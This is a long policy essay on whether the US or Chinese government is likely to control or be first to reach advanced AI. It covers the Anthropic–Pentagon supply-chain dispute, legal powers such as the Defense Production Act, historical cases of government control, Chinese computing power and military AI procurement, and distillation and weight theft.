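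Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The company did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

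On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

The ban on contractors using Claude to perform Pentagon contracts could cost Anthropic more than the contract it lost. It isn't clear, for example, whether the ban covers a weapons maker that uses Claude in its accounting software. National Law Review expects some contractors to avoid the question by dropping Anthropic entirely.

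The government had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit this description. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

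The second law, from 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that its motive was irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" follows a list of hostile acts and should have a similarly hostile meaning. Otherwise, she argued, the government could punish any contractor for a lawful restriction it disliked.

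Her worry seems justified. As National Law Review points out, the majority's reading could cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying or that sends out updates. That would include much of the software industry, an odd result for a law about sabotage.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he formally made it, so the reasons must have come afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive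 in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not seem to have decided by early December. Until it does, the ban on Pentagon work stands, but other parts of the federal government can still use Anthropic's products.

The dispute shows that the government can shut a developer out of military work, but not that it can make one obey. Anthropic kept its limits, and the appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. The lost contract was worth about 0.02% of that. A smaller company, or one that sold mainly to defence contractors, might well have given in.

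Excluding Anthropic also had a downside for the military. In September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), even though its own NSA had worked to keep Mythos.

The replacement suppliers also limit how the military can use their technology. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If OpenAI describes the contracts accurately, the Pentagon accepted much of what it had punished another company for demanding. The wording may differ in legally important ways, such as who decides whether the military has violated a limit.

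### The rule against disabling systems

Under Memorandum 11, which Trump signed during the dispute, no company may be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. The government can end the contract of a company that breaks this rule, and it must end its contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict how it uses their technology.

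Suppose a command centre uses a model to plan supply convoys, and the developer comes to disapprove of the war. Under this rule, the developer could refuse to renew the contract, but it could not switch the model off during an operation or send an update that made the model refuse to plan convoys.

This gives the government lasting control over its own copy of the model. It may already have had that control in Anthropic's case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude once it was installed on government networks. The appeals court still found a risk, because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

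The rule does not require a company to supply the next model, so it protects the government's existing access without giving the government control of the developer.

The rule also doesn't specify what the military may do with the model. In his and Horowitz's assessments, Nguyen points out that nobody has settled whether the company, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress should decide this, though he thinks Congress should.

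### Access before release

The government can also ask to see a model early, as Trump did with the 30-day request in his order of 2 June 2026. Broadband Breakfast describes the testing under the order as voluntary and run by the NSA. OpenAI supports federal testing but has suggested that a civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, might run it.

Such testing gives the government early access, but no control unless it also has the power to forbid a release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how testing could develop into such a power. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need permission both to start a run and to release the model. To make them cooperate, the government would let only compliant companies buy large numbers of the latest chips.

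Officials could then stop a company or hold back its model, but they still couldn't make the company train the model they wanted. Belfield's plan depends on frontier training staying so expensive that officials need to monitor only five to ten companies. He expects the full set of institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build, and most of them would need new laws.

Early tests are voluntary, but the government may already have more influence over companies than that implies. A company that refused a test would be refusing a large customer that can also restrict its exports, as the government reportedly did with Mythos 5.

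### Orders under existing law

The best-known law for compelling companies is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before others if he considers the orders necessary for national defence. He can also direct how companies distribute scarce materials and services. Wilfully disobeying is a crime, but the maximum fine is $10,000. In 2020 Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators.

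For AI, the act would probably work best for obtaining computing power. A government could order chip makers to supply its data centres first, or order a cloud company to run a government training job before its customers' work. The companies already sell these products and services, so they would struggle to argue that the act does not cover them. The government would then be first by building the AI itself if its own team directed the training and kept the weights.

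It is much less certain that the act could make a developer train a different model. The act's regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. The Pentagon might argue that Claude without its limits is the same product with a few refusals removed. Anthropic might argue that it is a new product, or that dictating what its model says would violate freedom of speech. No court seems to have decided the question.

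The Pentagon considered trying to take control of Anthropic. Before Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said officials had threatened it with both that designation and the Defense Production Act. He pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. The Pentagon chose to exclude Anthropic, perhaps because it is easier to stop using a product than to force a company to redesign it.

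A successful order under the act would put the government first by giving it control, at least of the model or service the order covers. But the act gives the government power over companies' products, not over where researchers work. If the people who understood the model resigned in protest, the government would have the weights but would struggle to improve them.

Presidents have also had trouble seizing companies. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike. He did not rely on a law that authorized the seizure, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A president who wanted to seize an AI developer would probably need Congress to authorize it.

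Congress has authorised a government takeover of private companies before. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law passed in 1916, and their owners got them back in 1920 with compensation. The Constitution requires such compensation, which would be a serious obstacle to taking over AI companies. Paying for Anthropic at its reported valuation would cost almost as much as the whole defence bill proposed for 2027.

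### The forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the government to get control without an open seizure. In Situational Awareness (2024), he forecast that some form of government project to build general AI would exist by 2027 or 2028. He thinks the leading developers would agree to merge, more or less voluntarily, and that Congress would provide trillions of dollars. A few hundred of the best researchers would move to a secure site. The arrangement could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or be a joint venture between the government, the developers and the cloud companies.

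Aschenbrenner bases the forecast on how governments behave in emergencies. In early 2020 officials ignored COVID-19 for weeks, and then Congress approved emergency spending worth more than a tenth of the American economy. Work on the atomic bomb also started slowly. Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his early research, and the full project began more than two years after Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. Aschenbrenner expects an alarming demonstration, such as an AI system that hacks vital networks by itself, to cause a similar change of mood around 2026 or 2027.

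He gives four main reasons why officials would then take over: companies cannot protect their models from foreign spies, an unelected executive should not command a decisive weapon, competing companies will neglect safety, and only a state can manage the international crisis that follows. Only the first is about something a government may do better than a company in practice. The others are about who should have authority, so his forecast doesn't depend on the military being good at AI.

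By late 2026, Mythos's hacking abilities were arguably something like the alarming demonstration Aschenbrenner had predicted. The government responded with voluntary tests, export restrictions and efforts to buy more AI. No merger had taken place, and Congress had not provided anything close to trillions of dollars. This is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast, but his deadline has not passed, and his own account implies that little would happen until shortly before the change.

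The forecast is also so loose that it would be hard to prove wrong. If the project can look like a defence contract with Boeing, a supporter could claim that today's Pentagon contracts are an early version of it. A fairer test would be whether the government directs the main training run of at least one leading developer by the end of 2028. If it did, it would count as first by control, or as first by building if it also paid for the run and held the weights. Full nationalisation would also make the government the builder, although the company would already have done most of the work.

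### The security case

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) make the most detailed argument for a national project. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, data centre builders and staff at the leading developers.

They argue that an American lead is worthless while rivals can steal or sabotage the work, so security has to come before speed. They think companies will not provide enough security, because it slows research and a company that slows down alone loses to its competitors. A government can vet staff, run counterintelligence and pay for protection that earns no profit. It also needs to act early, since a data centre takes years to build and the strongest protection cannot be added afterwards.

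Many of Harris and Harris's sources are anonymous and parts of the text are blacked out, so readers cannot check some of the strongest claims. People who work in security may also tend to see security as the main problem. But the argument about incentives is convincing and does not depend on secret evidence. It supports government protection of the developers more than government ownership, and Harris and Harris recommend most of the measures whether or not a national project begins.

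Most of the specialists Harris and Harris asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project from day to day, because they thought AI moved too fast. Harris and Harris therefore propose a partnership in which a government department oversees the project, including its security and chain of command, while the companies do the research.

They also doubt that the government could pay for everything. Large technology companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of what Congress controls through annual spending bills. So the plan keeps private investors and promises them returns from models that are safe to sell. The government would reach advanced AI first by controlling the companies, provided that its supervisors could overrule them in practice. That might be difficult if the supervisors depended on the companies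 for every technical judgement.

### Arguments against a takeover

The reply to Aschenbrenner mentioned at the start accepts his main premises, including that general AI will be essential to military power. It rejects his conclusion because the same reasoning would have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. Every modern weapon depends on electricity, and a country without it could not fight one that had it, yet private companies developed most of it and the military buys it like any other customer. Steel and computing have a similar history.

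States can do this because they usually need to keep only the last steps of production secret. Anyone can buy electricity and many can make jet engines, but a rival cannot build a B-2 bomber without the plans and engineers who know how to use them. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controls much more of the supply chain. General AI would be more like the bomber if it needed a lot of secret data and special software to be useful in war.

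Much therefore depends on how much work it takes to adapt a finished model for military use. In 2024 it seemed to take a lot. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in a test of real programming tasks, while software built around a model raised this to between 14% and 23%. But a small company could build such software in a few months, so needing it would not delay a rival for long. Developers have since trained much more of this ability into the models themselves. A stolen model would now give a rival most of what it needed, which makes AI more like a nuclear weapon than like electricity.

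Even so, a government can guard a model without owning the company that made it. Lockheed Martin, a private company, builds secret aircraft under strict government rules. The comparison with electricity probably understates the risk of theft, but it correctly suggests that governments have cheaper options than a takeover. In 2026, the American government mostly bought from developers.

A government might also act too late. If several companies and countries could already build similar systems by the time officials became alarmed, seizing one developer might give the government only a year's lead. But if the final steps need enormous data centres, a government that controlled the chips could still keep everyone else behind.

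Chessen and Martell (2025) argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that a secret military project would be a mistake, mainly because secrecy would destroy public trust and concentrate power in a few hands. Martell was the first head of the Pentagon's AI office, so he is not hostile to military AI. They write that nuclear power caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public support partly because people associated it with the bomb. They also warn that China might win a race to build power stations and data centres.

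They think the country that gains most from general AI will be the one that uses it most widely, and they doubt that a secret project could bring about such wide use. They prefer a public programme like Apollo, which would pay for energy, safety research, shared data and education, and would help small businesses adopt AI. The government would support the whole industry without commanding it.

These are good reasons for a president not to start a Manhattan Project for AI, but they are weaker evidence that no president will start one. Governments often act unwisely in a crisis, and Chessen and Martell do not claim that the US government would follow their advice.

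### How often the government has controlled new technologies

One exploratory study estimated how often the US government had controlled important innovations, using 27.5 cases from 1886 to 2023 that Bill Anderson-Samways collected. He chose general-purpose technologies that spread through the economy, ambitious goals that a scientific field had openly pursued and reached, and important technologies with both civilian and military uses.

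The study counted an innovation as government-controlled if, just before the first success, the American government could make at least half of the important decisions about its development and use. Joint projects with companies could qualify, but ordinary regulation did not. This definition covers cases where the government is first because it builds the technology itself, and the stronger forms of being first by controlling the developer. It excludes cases where the government only has access to the technology.

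By this definition the government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 innovations, or 28%. The fractions arise because several developers shared some of the technologies. The rate varied with circumstances:

| Group | Cases | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| Costly projects | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper projects | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

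A project counted as costly if the same share of today's economy would be more than a billion dollars. General AI will probably be costly, so the study gave each costly case three times the weight of a cheaper one:

(3 × 3 + 4.7) ÷ (3 × 8 + 19.5) ≈ 31%

A separate calculation gave 30% assuming ten years of cold war with China followed by mostly peaceful years, and 20% assuming ten years of peace. The study presents these figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

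The difference between 38% and 24% could easily be chance. If the eight costly cases were a random sample, which they are not, a standard 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 9% to 76%.

A critic of the study also disputed how it classified some cases. The study classified the aeroplane as having no government control because the Wright brothers worked independently, but the critic noted that Boeing and Lockheed worked for the government during the Second World War. The study classified the decoding of the human genome the same way, although the government started and largely funded it. If the genome is one of the eight costly cases, correcting that label alone would raise the share of those cases under government control from 38% to 50%. The critic also found the list arbitrary because it includes both a field as broad as nanotechnology and a single experiment on viruses.

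The study's author replied that the labels were reasonable approximations and that nobody knows which stage of general AI will be decisive. That is a fair defence of using a rough average, but it also shows how little we can learn from one. If the decisive step was the invention of neural networks, academics took it decades ago, partly with money from the US Navy, but if it is the final training run, the result depends on who controls the company at the time.

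The study still gives some reason not to dismiss a takeover. The American government has controlled important technologies fairly often, especially in wartime, and the study found no clear decline in this control over the whole period from 1886 to 2023. Government employees finished the work in about 78% of the cases the government controlled. An AI project would probably be different, because nearly all the people who could finish it work for companies.

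A state that took over a developer could well be the first to reach general AI, but it would succeed because of its laws and money. Military simulations have no part in any of these plans, and government supercomputers have only a small one. Harris and Harris chose the Department of Energy, which owns the fastest government machines, to lead a national project. They valued its experience with infrastructure, security and energy, but conceded that it had little experience with the kind of supercomputer that trains modern AI.

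## Whether the argument holds better for China

The argument might fit China better than the United States. A Chinese military university designs some of the country's fastest supercomputers, the government reveals less about its projects, and officials who want something from a company have little to fear from courts or legislators.

### State computing power

The National University of Defense Technology, which reports to China's top military command, built the Tianhe series of supercomputers. Tianhe-2 led the TOP500 from 2013 until 2016. Premise 1 fits China better in this respect, because the Pentagon would have to borrow the Department of Energy's machines.

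After the United States restricted exports to several Chinese supercomputing centres, China stopped entering its newest machines in the ranking. Scientific papers and press reports still pointed to at least two exascale machines by about 2021, a new Tianhe and a new Sunway. China has since returned to the ranking with LineShine, which is now in first place.

In 2022 researchers from Tsinghua University and other institutions described BaGuaLu, software for training very large language models on the new Sunway, one of the unlisted machines. Running BaGuaLu, the machine reached about 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, it would perform 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, a fifteenth of the estimate for El Capitan, and would need nearly 16 years to match Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The engineers may have improved the software since, but probably not by enough to make the machine competitive.

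China also has a national computing network. Its Eastern Data, Western Computing programme began in 2022, and planners chose eight regions as hubs for data centres. Several are in the west, where land and power are cheap, and are supposed to serve users in the crowded east. The network helps customers find and rent computing power from many owners, but it doesn't combine their machines into one computer, because a single training run is hard to spread over long distances and different makes of chip. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, calls China's computing infrastructure fragmented. Chinese media reported in 2025 that up to 80% of newly built AI capacity was idle.

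The Chinese government put the country's total AI computing power in mid-2025 at 7.88 × 10²⁰ operations per second. If that is a 16-bit speed, as it appears to be, it equals about 800,000 H100s, slightly more than Meta had at Prometheus alone in May 2026. A secret frontier project of the 670,000 H100-equivalents estimated earlier would have needed over four-fifths of that total. China has added chips since then, and the official count may not include smuggled ones, but hiding a project that large would be even harder in China than in the United States.

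American export controls are a major reason for the shortage. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China had about 15%. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a larger gap, based on an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Pilz and colleagues counted machines by location, while IFP compared the computing power developers can use.

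Electricity does not make up for this. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that the real limit is the supply of advanced chips and memory. Cheap power mainly makes less efficient chips more affordable to run.

Chinese companies get around the controls by renting restricted chips in other Asian countries, and Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that some of Nvidia's B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, a state-owned company. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict the rentals. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, suppliers will need permission to sell to data centres that give Chinese companies more computing power than about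 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The Chinese Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". The rule takes effect 90 days after its publication, so its results will not be visible before 2027.

No reliable public estimate seems to exist of how much of China's AI computing power belongs to the state. The worldwide company share of 80% is a poor guide to China, where state-owned telephone companies run large data centres and can be counted as either companies or government. But the split matters less than the total, which would limit even a government willing to commandeer every chip. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that America's technology giants each have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined. A Chinese project that pooled its companies' chips might therefore only match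 one of those giants, whereas pooling could give an American project several times the computing power of any rival.

### War games and AI commanders

Chinese researchers have published a good deal about AI in war games, though nearly all the results come from their own tests. An early success came in a public war-gaming contest in 2017, when CASIA-Prophet, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, beat human teams 7 to 1. As with AlphaDogfight, this shows that a program can win under the rules of one game.

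In 2024 researchers at the Joint Operations College of the National Defence University, which trains senior officers, described a "virtual commander", a program that takes the place of senior officers in large computer war games. These games need someone to make the top-level decisions, and senior officers do not have time to play hundreds of rounds. According to the South China Morning Post, the designers gave the program an adjustable personality and limited its memory so that it forgets things as a person would.

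Those features make sense in a program meant to imitate a human commander, though they would be odd in one meant to find the best strategy. The program also lets a simulation run without people, as machine learning requires. To find out whether its decisions are any good, the college would have to let experienced officers play against it under published rules, preferably with outsiders keeping score.

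In a 2023 paper, researchers at another military school, the Information Engineering University, described a system that turned battlefield information into questions for two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark. They reported that in a scenario based on the 2011 American intervention in Libya, Ernie correctly predicted the next American move after several rounds of questions. But accounts of that war were almost certainly in Ernie's training data, so the answer may have come from those accounts. An invented war would have been a better test. Baidu said it had no partnership with the university.

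The boldest claim comes from Xi'an Technological University. According to Reuters, its researchers said in 2025 that a system using DeepSeek's model had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. A language model cannot write a sentence in the less than 5 milliseconds this allows per scenario, so either many copies ran at once or a much simpler program did most of the assessing. The figure also measures only the speed of the assessments, not their accuracy.

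Chinese military researchers have also tested AI pilots in real aircraft. In 2023 a team from the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center reported that a small drone flown by an AI program took about 90 seconds to beat one controlled by a person on the ground. The test resembled the American X-62A flights but used small drones, and no outside observer seems to have confirmed the result.

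None of these publications reports a skill that carried over from war games to other intellectual work, so premise 2 has no more support in China than in the United States. Some of them suggest the opposite, because the researchers took their general models from companies.

### Developer or customer

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. President Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the 2010s. Procurement records suggest that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, advertises for what it needs and companies compete to supply it. That would be a more ordinary relationship than foreign descriptions sometimes suggest, in which the policy turns every Chinese AI company into a branch of the PLA.

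CSET found 343 AI-related equipment contracts among more than 66,000 public PLA and state defence company records from 2020. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* studied more recent awards. Of the 338 organisations it examined, nearly three-quarters were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. The old state-owned weapons makers may still receive much of the spending, because this is a share of suppliers, not of money.

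The PLA now buys language models in the same way. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others, many of them trained on American-designed chips. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents over six months that specified tools based on DeepSeek's models. The PLA clearly prefers DeepSeek. A Reuters article published in The Jerusalem Post in October 2025 reported that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek and only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

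Reuters could not verify all the tenders. The platform that Jamestown Foundation searched posts around 25,000 notices a day, so a few dozen are a tiny share, and the most secret purchases presumably never appear there. A tender also shows only what an officer wanted to buy. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, Recorded Future says it is unclear how widely the PLA will use such systems or how well they will work. It also warns that a model trained to follow Communist Party ideology could mislead the analysts who rely on it.

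The PLA does some development of its own, but the best-known example is built on Meta's open model Llama. In 2024, researchers from institutions including the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, described ChatBIT, a tool for military questions that they made by training Llama further on about 100,000 military dialogues. That is far too little data to create a new general model, though it could teach an existing one some military vocabulary. The academy's use of an old American model is some evidence that the PLA did not have a strong secret model in 2024.

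So the PLA is mostly a customer, though its access is unusually secure. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the PLA can copy a model, remove its refusals and keep it for good. No Chinese company could do to the PLA what the Pentagon feared Anthropic might do. But open models don't give the PLA earlier access than others, because anyone, including the Pentagon, can download the same weights on the same day.

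The PLA would struggle to replace these companies with its own staff. Its universities and academies give it more uniformed researchers than the Pentagon has, but even the leading companies are short of people. Qian writes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025 and that Chinese developers pay about an eighth of American salaries. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American ones in 2025. China educates many of the world's best AI researchers, so the government could probably staff a national project, but it would have to take researchers from the companies that now build its best models.

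China differs most from the United States in the government's control over companies. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support intelligence work, and the Communist Party has committees inside large companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, that of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. A government that can do this could presumably make DeepSeek hand over a model before its release, without years of litigation. China is therefore well placed to be first by control, provided that a Chinese company is first.

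### How far Chinese models trail

China's best models come from companies. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides these companies into technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and startups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). Another startup, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

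Independent measurements are less favorable to Chinese models. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* cites a joint American and British government assessment that K3 is about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average.

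Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a similar figure to a Senate subcommittee on 19 May 2026. According to The Cipher Brief, he said that strength in chips, power, innovation and capital "gives us this six to 12 month lead", and that the lead had grown by a few months in the latest government evaluation. He was describing the work of American companies and did not claim that the Pentagon had a separate lead. More recently, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightened its restrictions.

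Some reports compare test scores, which makes the gap sound much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts it at 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%. The other estimates measure time, and a small difference in score can take months to close. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index in 2026, which is about 5% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but amounts to four months of progress.

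The figures in months probably understate the American lead, because they count from the day a model is released. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American developers often use their best models internally before release, while Chinese developers seem to release theirs quickly. For the Chinese military to lead today, it would therefore need a hidden model more than roughly nine months ahead of the best public Chinese one.

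### Distillation

A country that is behind can also copy stronger models through distillation. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation "simply means" prompting a model for outputs that can serve as another model's training data. A developer needs access to the stronger model, a large set of useful questions, a reasonably good model of its own to train, and chips to train it on.

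A Reuters investigation, carried in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, describes a case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and compiled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on them.

Distillation saves a lot of computing because the developer starts with good solutions that a developer at the frontier has to find by trial and error. Hindustan Times reports that a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger DeepSeek model. Developers everywhere distil their own models like this to make cheaper versions.

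The dispute is about distilling American models without permission. Early in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September it had accused five Chinese companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months. That month NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

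Some of the details cannot be right. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and neither American model was available until after the middle of that year. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, so the agencies may just have carelessly merged several campaigns. The accusation does not depend on those two models, but the error is a reason for some caution about the agencies' account of which model came from which.

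Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. According to Reuters, they told American officials at a meeting in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened "countermeasures" in September. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation to spread AI through industry but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

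It is hard to say how much of China's progress comes from this. IFP calculates that the American advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation wins back about half:

13 months − 6.5 months = 6.5 months

The result is close to the gap others have measured, though IFP had little evidence for the size of the distillation effect. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said engineering, algorithms and data mattered as much. Kyle Chan likewise argued in testimony to a House committee that distillation can improve a model only so much and does not fully explain China's progress. Developers elsewhere have studied and borrowed DeepSeek's efficiency methods, which supports his argument.

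Better defences may soon show how much distillation matters. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious accounts. Anthropic, which has an interest in reporting success, says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the measures hold and IFP is right, the gap should grow noticeably during 2027. If the gap stays at six or seven months despite the measures, distillation mattered less than the American agencies believe.

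### Stolen weights, and why copying rarely creates a lead

Stealing a model's weights would give China the whole model instead of a sample of its answers. A thief needs either a way into the developer's network or an employee with access, and then has to get a very large file out unnoticed. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3, takes up about 2,800 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. That fits on one ordinary hard disk, but a developer could make the transfer slow enough to detect by limiting how much data can leave its network. The thief also needs enough chips to run the model for many users.

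There seems to be no public case of China stealing an American frontier model's weights. In the nearest known case, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing AI secrets to benefit Chinese companies. He took documents about Google's chips and the software that runs its AI supercomputers. These would help someone build a training system, but they were not a finished model.

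Copying closes a gap more easily than it creates a lead because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but cannot overtake it while holding the rope. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought distillation would let them catch up with the original models but rarely surpass them. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

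Stolen weights have a similar limit. Stealing a model's weights would give China that model immediately, but the developer would still have its researchers, records and chips, and would probably be training a successor. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China steals both weights and research secrets but never fully closes the gap, because it has less computing power to improve on what it stole. This is a scenario rather than evidence, and it could be wrong if a few clever ideas turned out to matter more than chips.

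China could also overtake the United States if American developers stopped improving their models. Even a slower rival that started from a stolen model would eventually surpass it. Distillation would help much less, since there would be no new answers to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes for this reason that American developers could slow down considerably before losing their lead, though that depends on the chip controls holding.

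Even without a pause, theft could give the PLA a temporary advantage. If Chinese spies stole a model that its developer was withholding from the public, as Anthropic withheld Mythos, the PLA would have access ahead of nearly every other user in the world, although the American company that built the model would still be using it.
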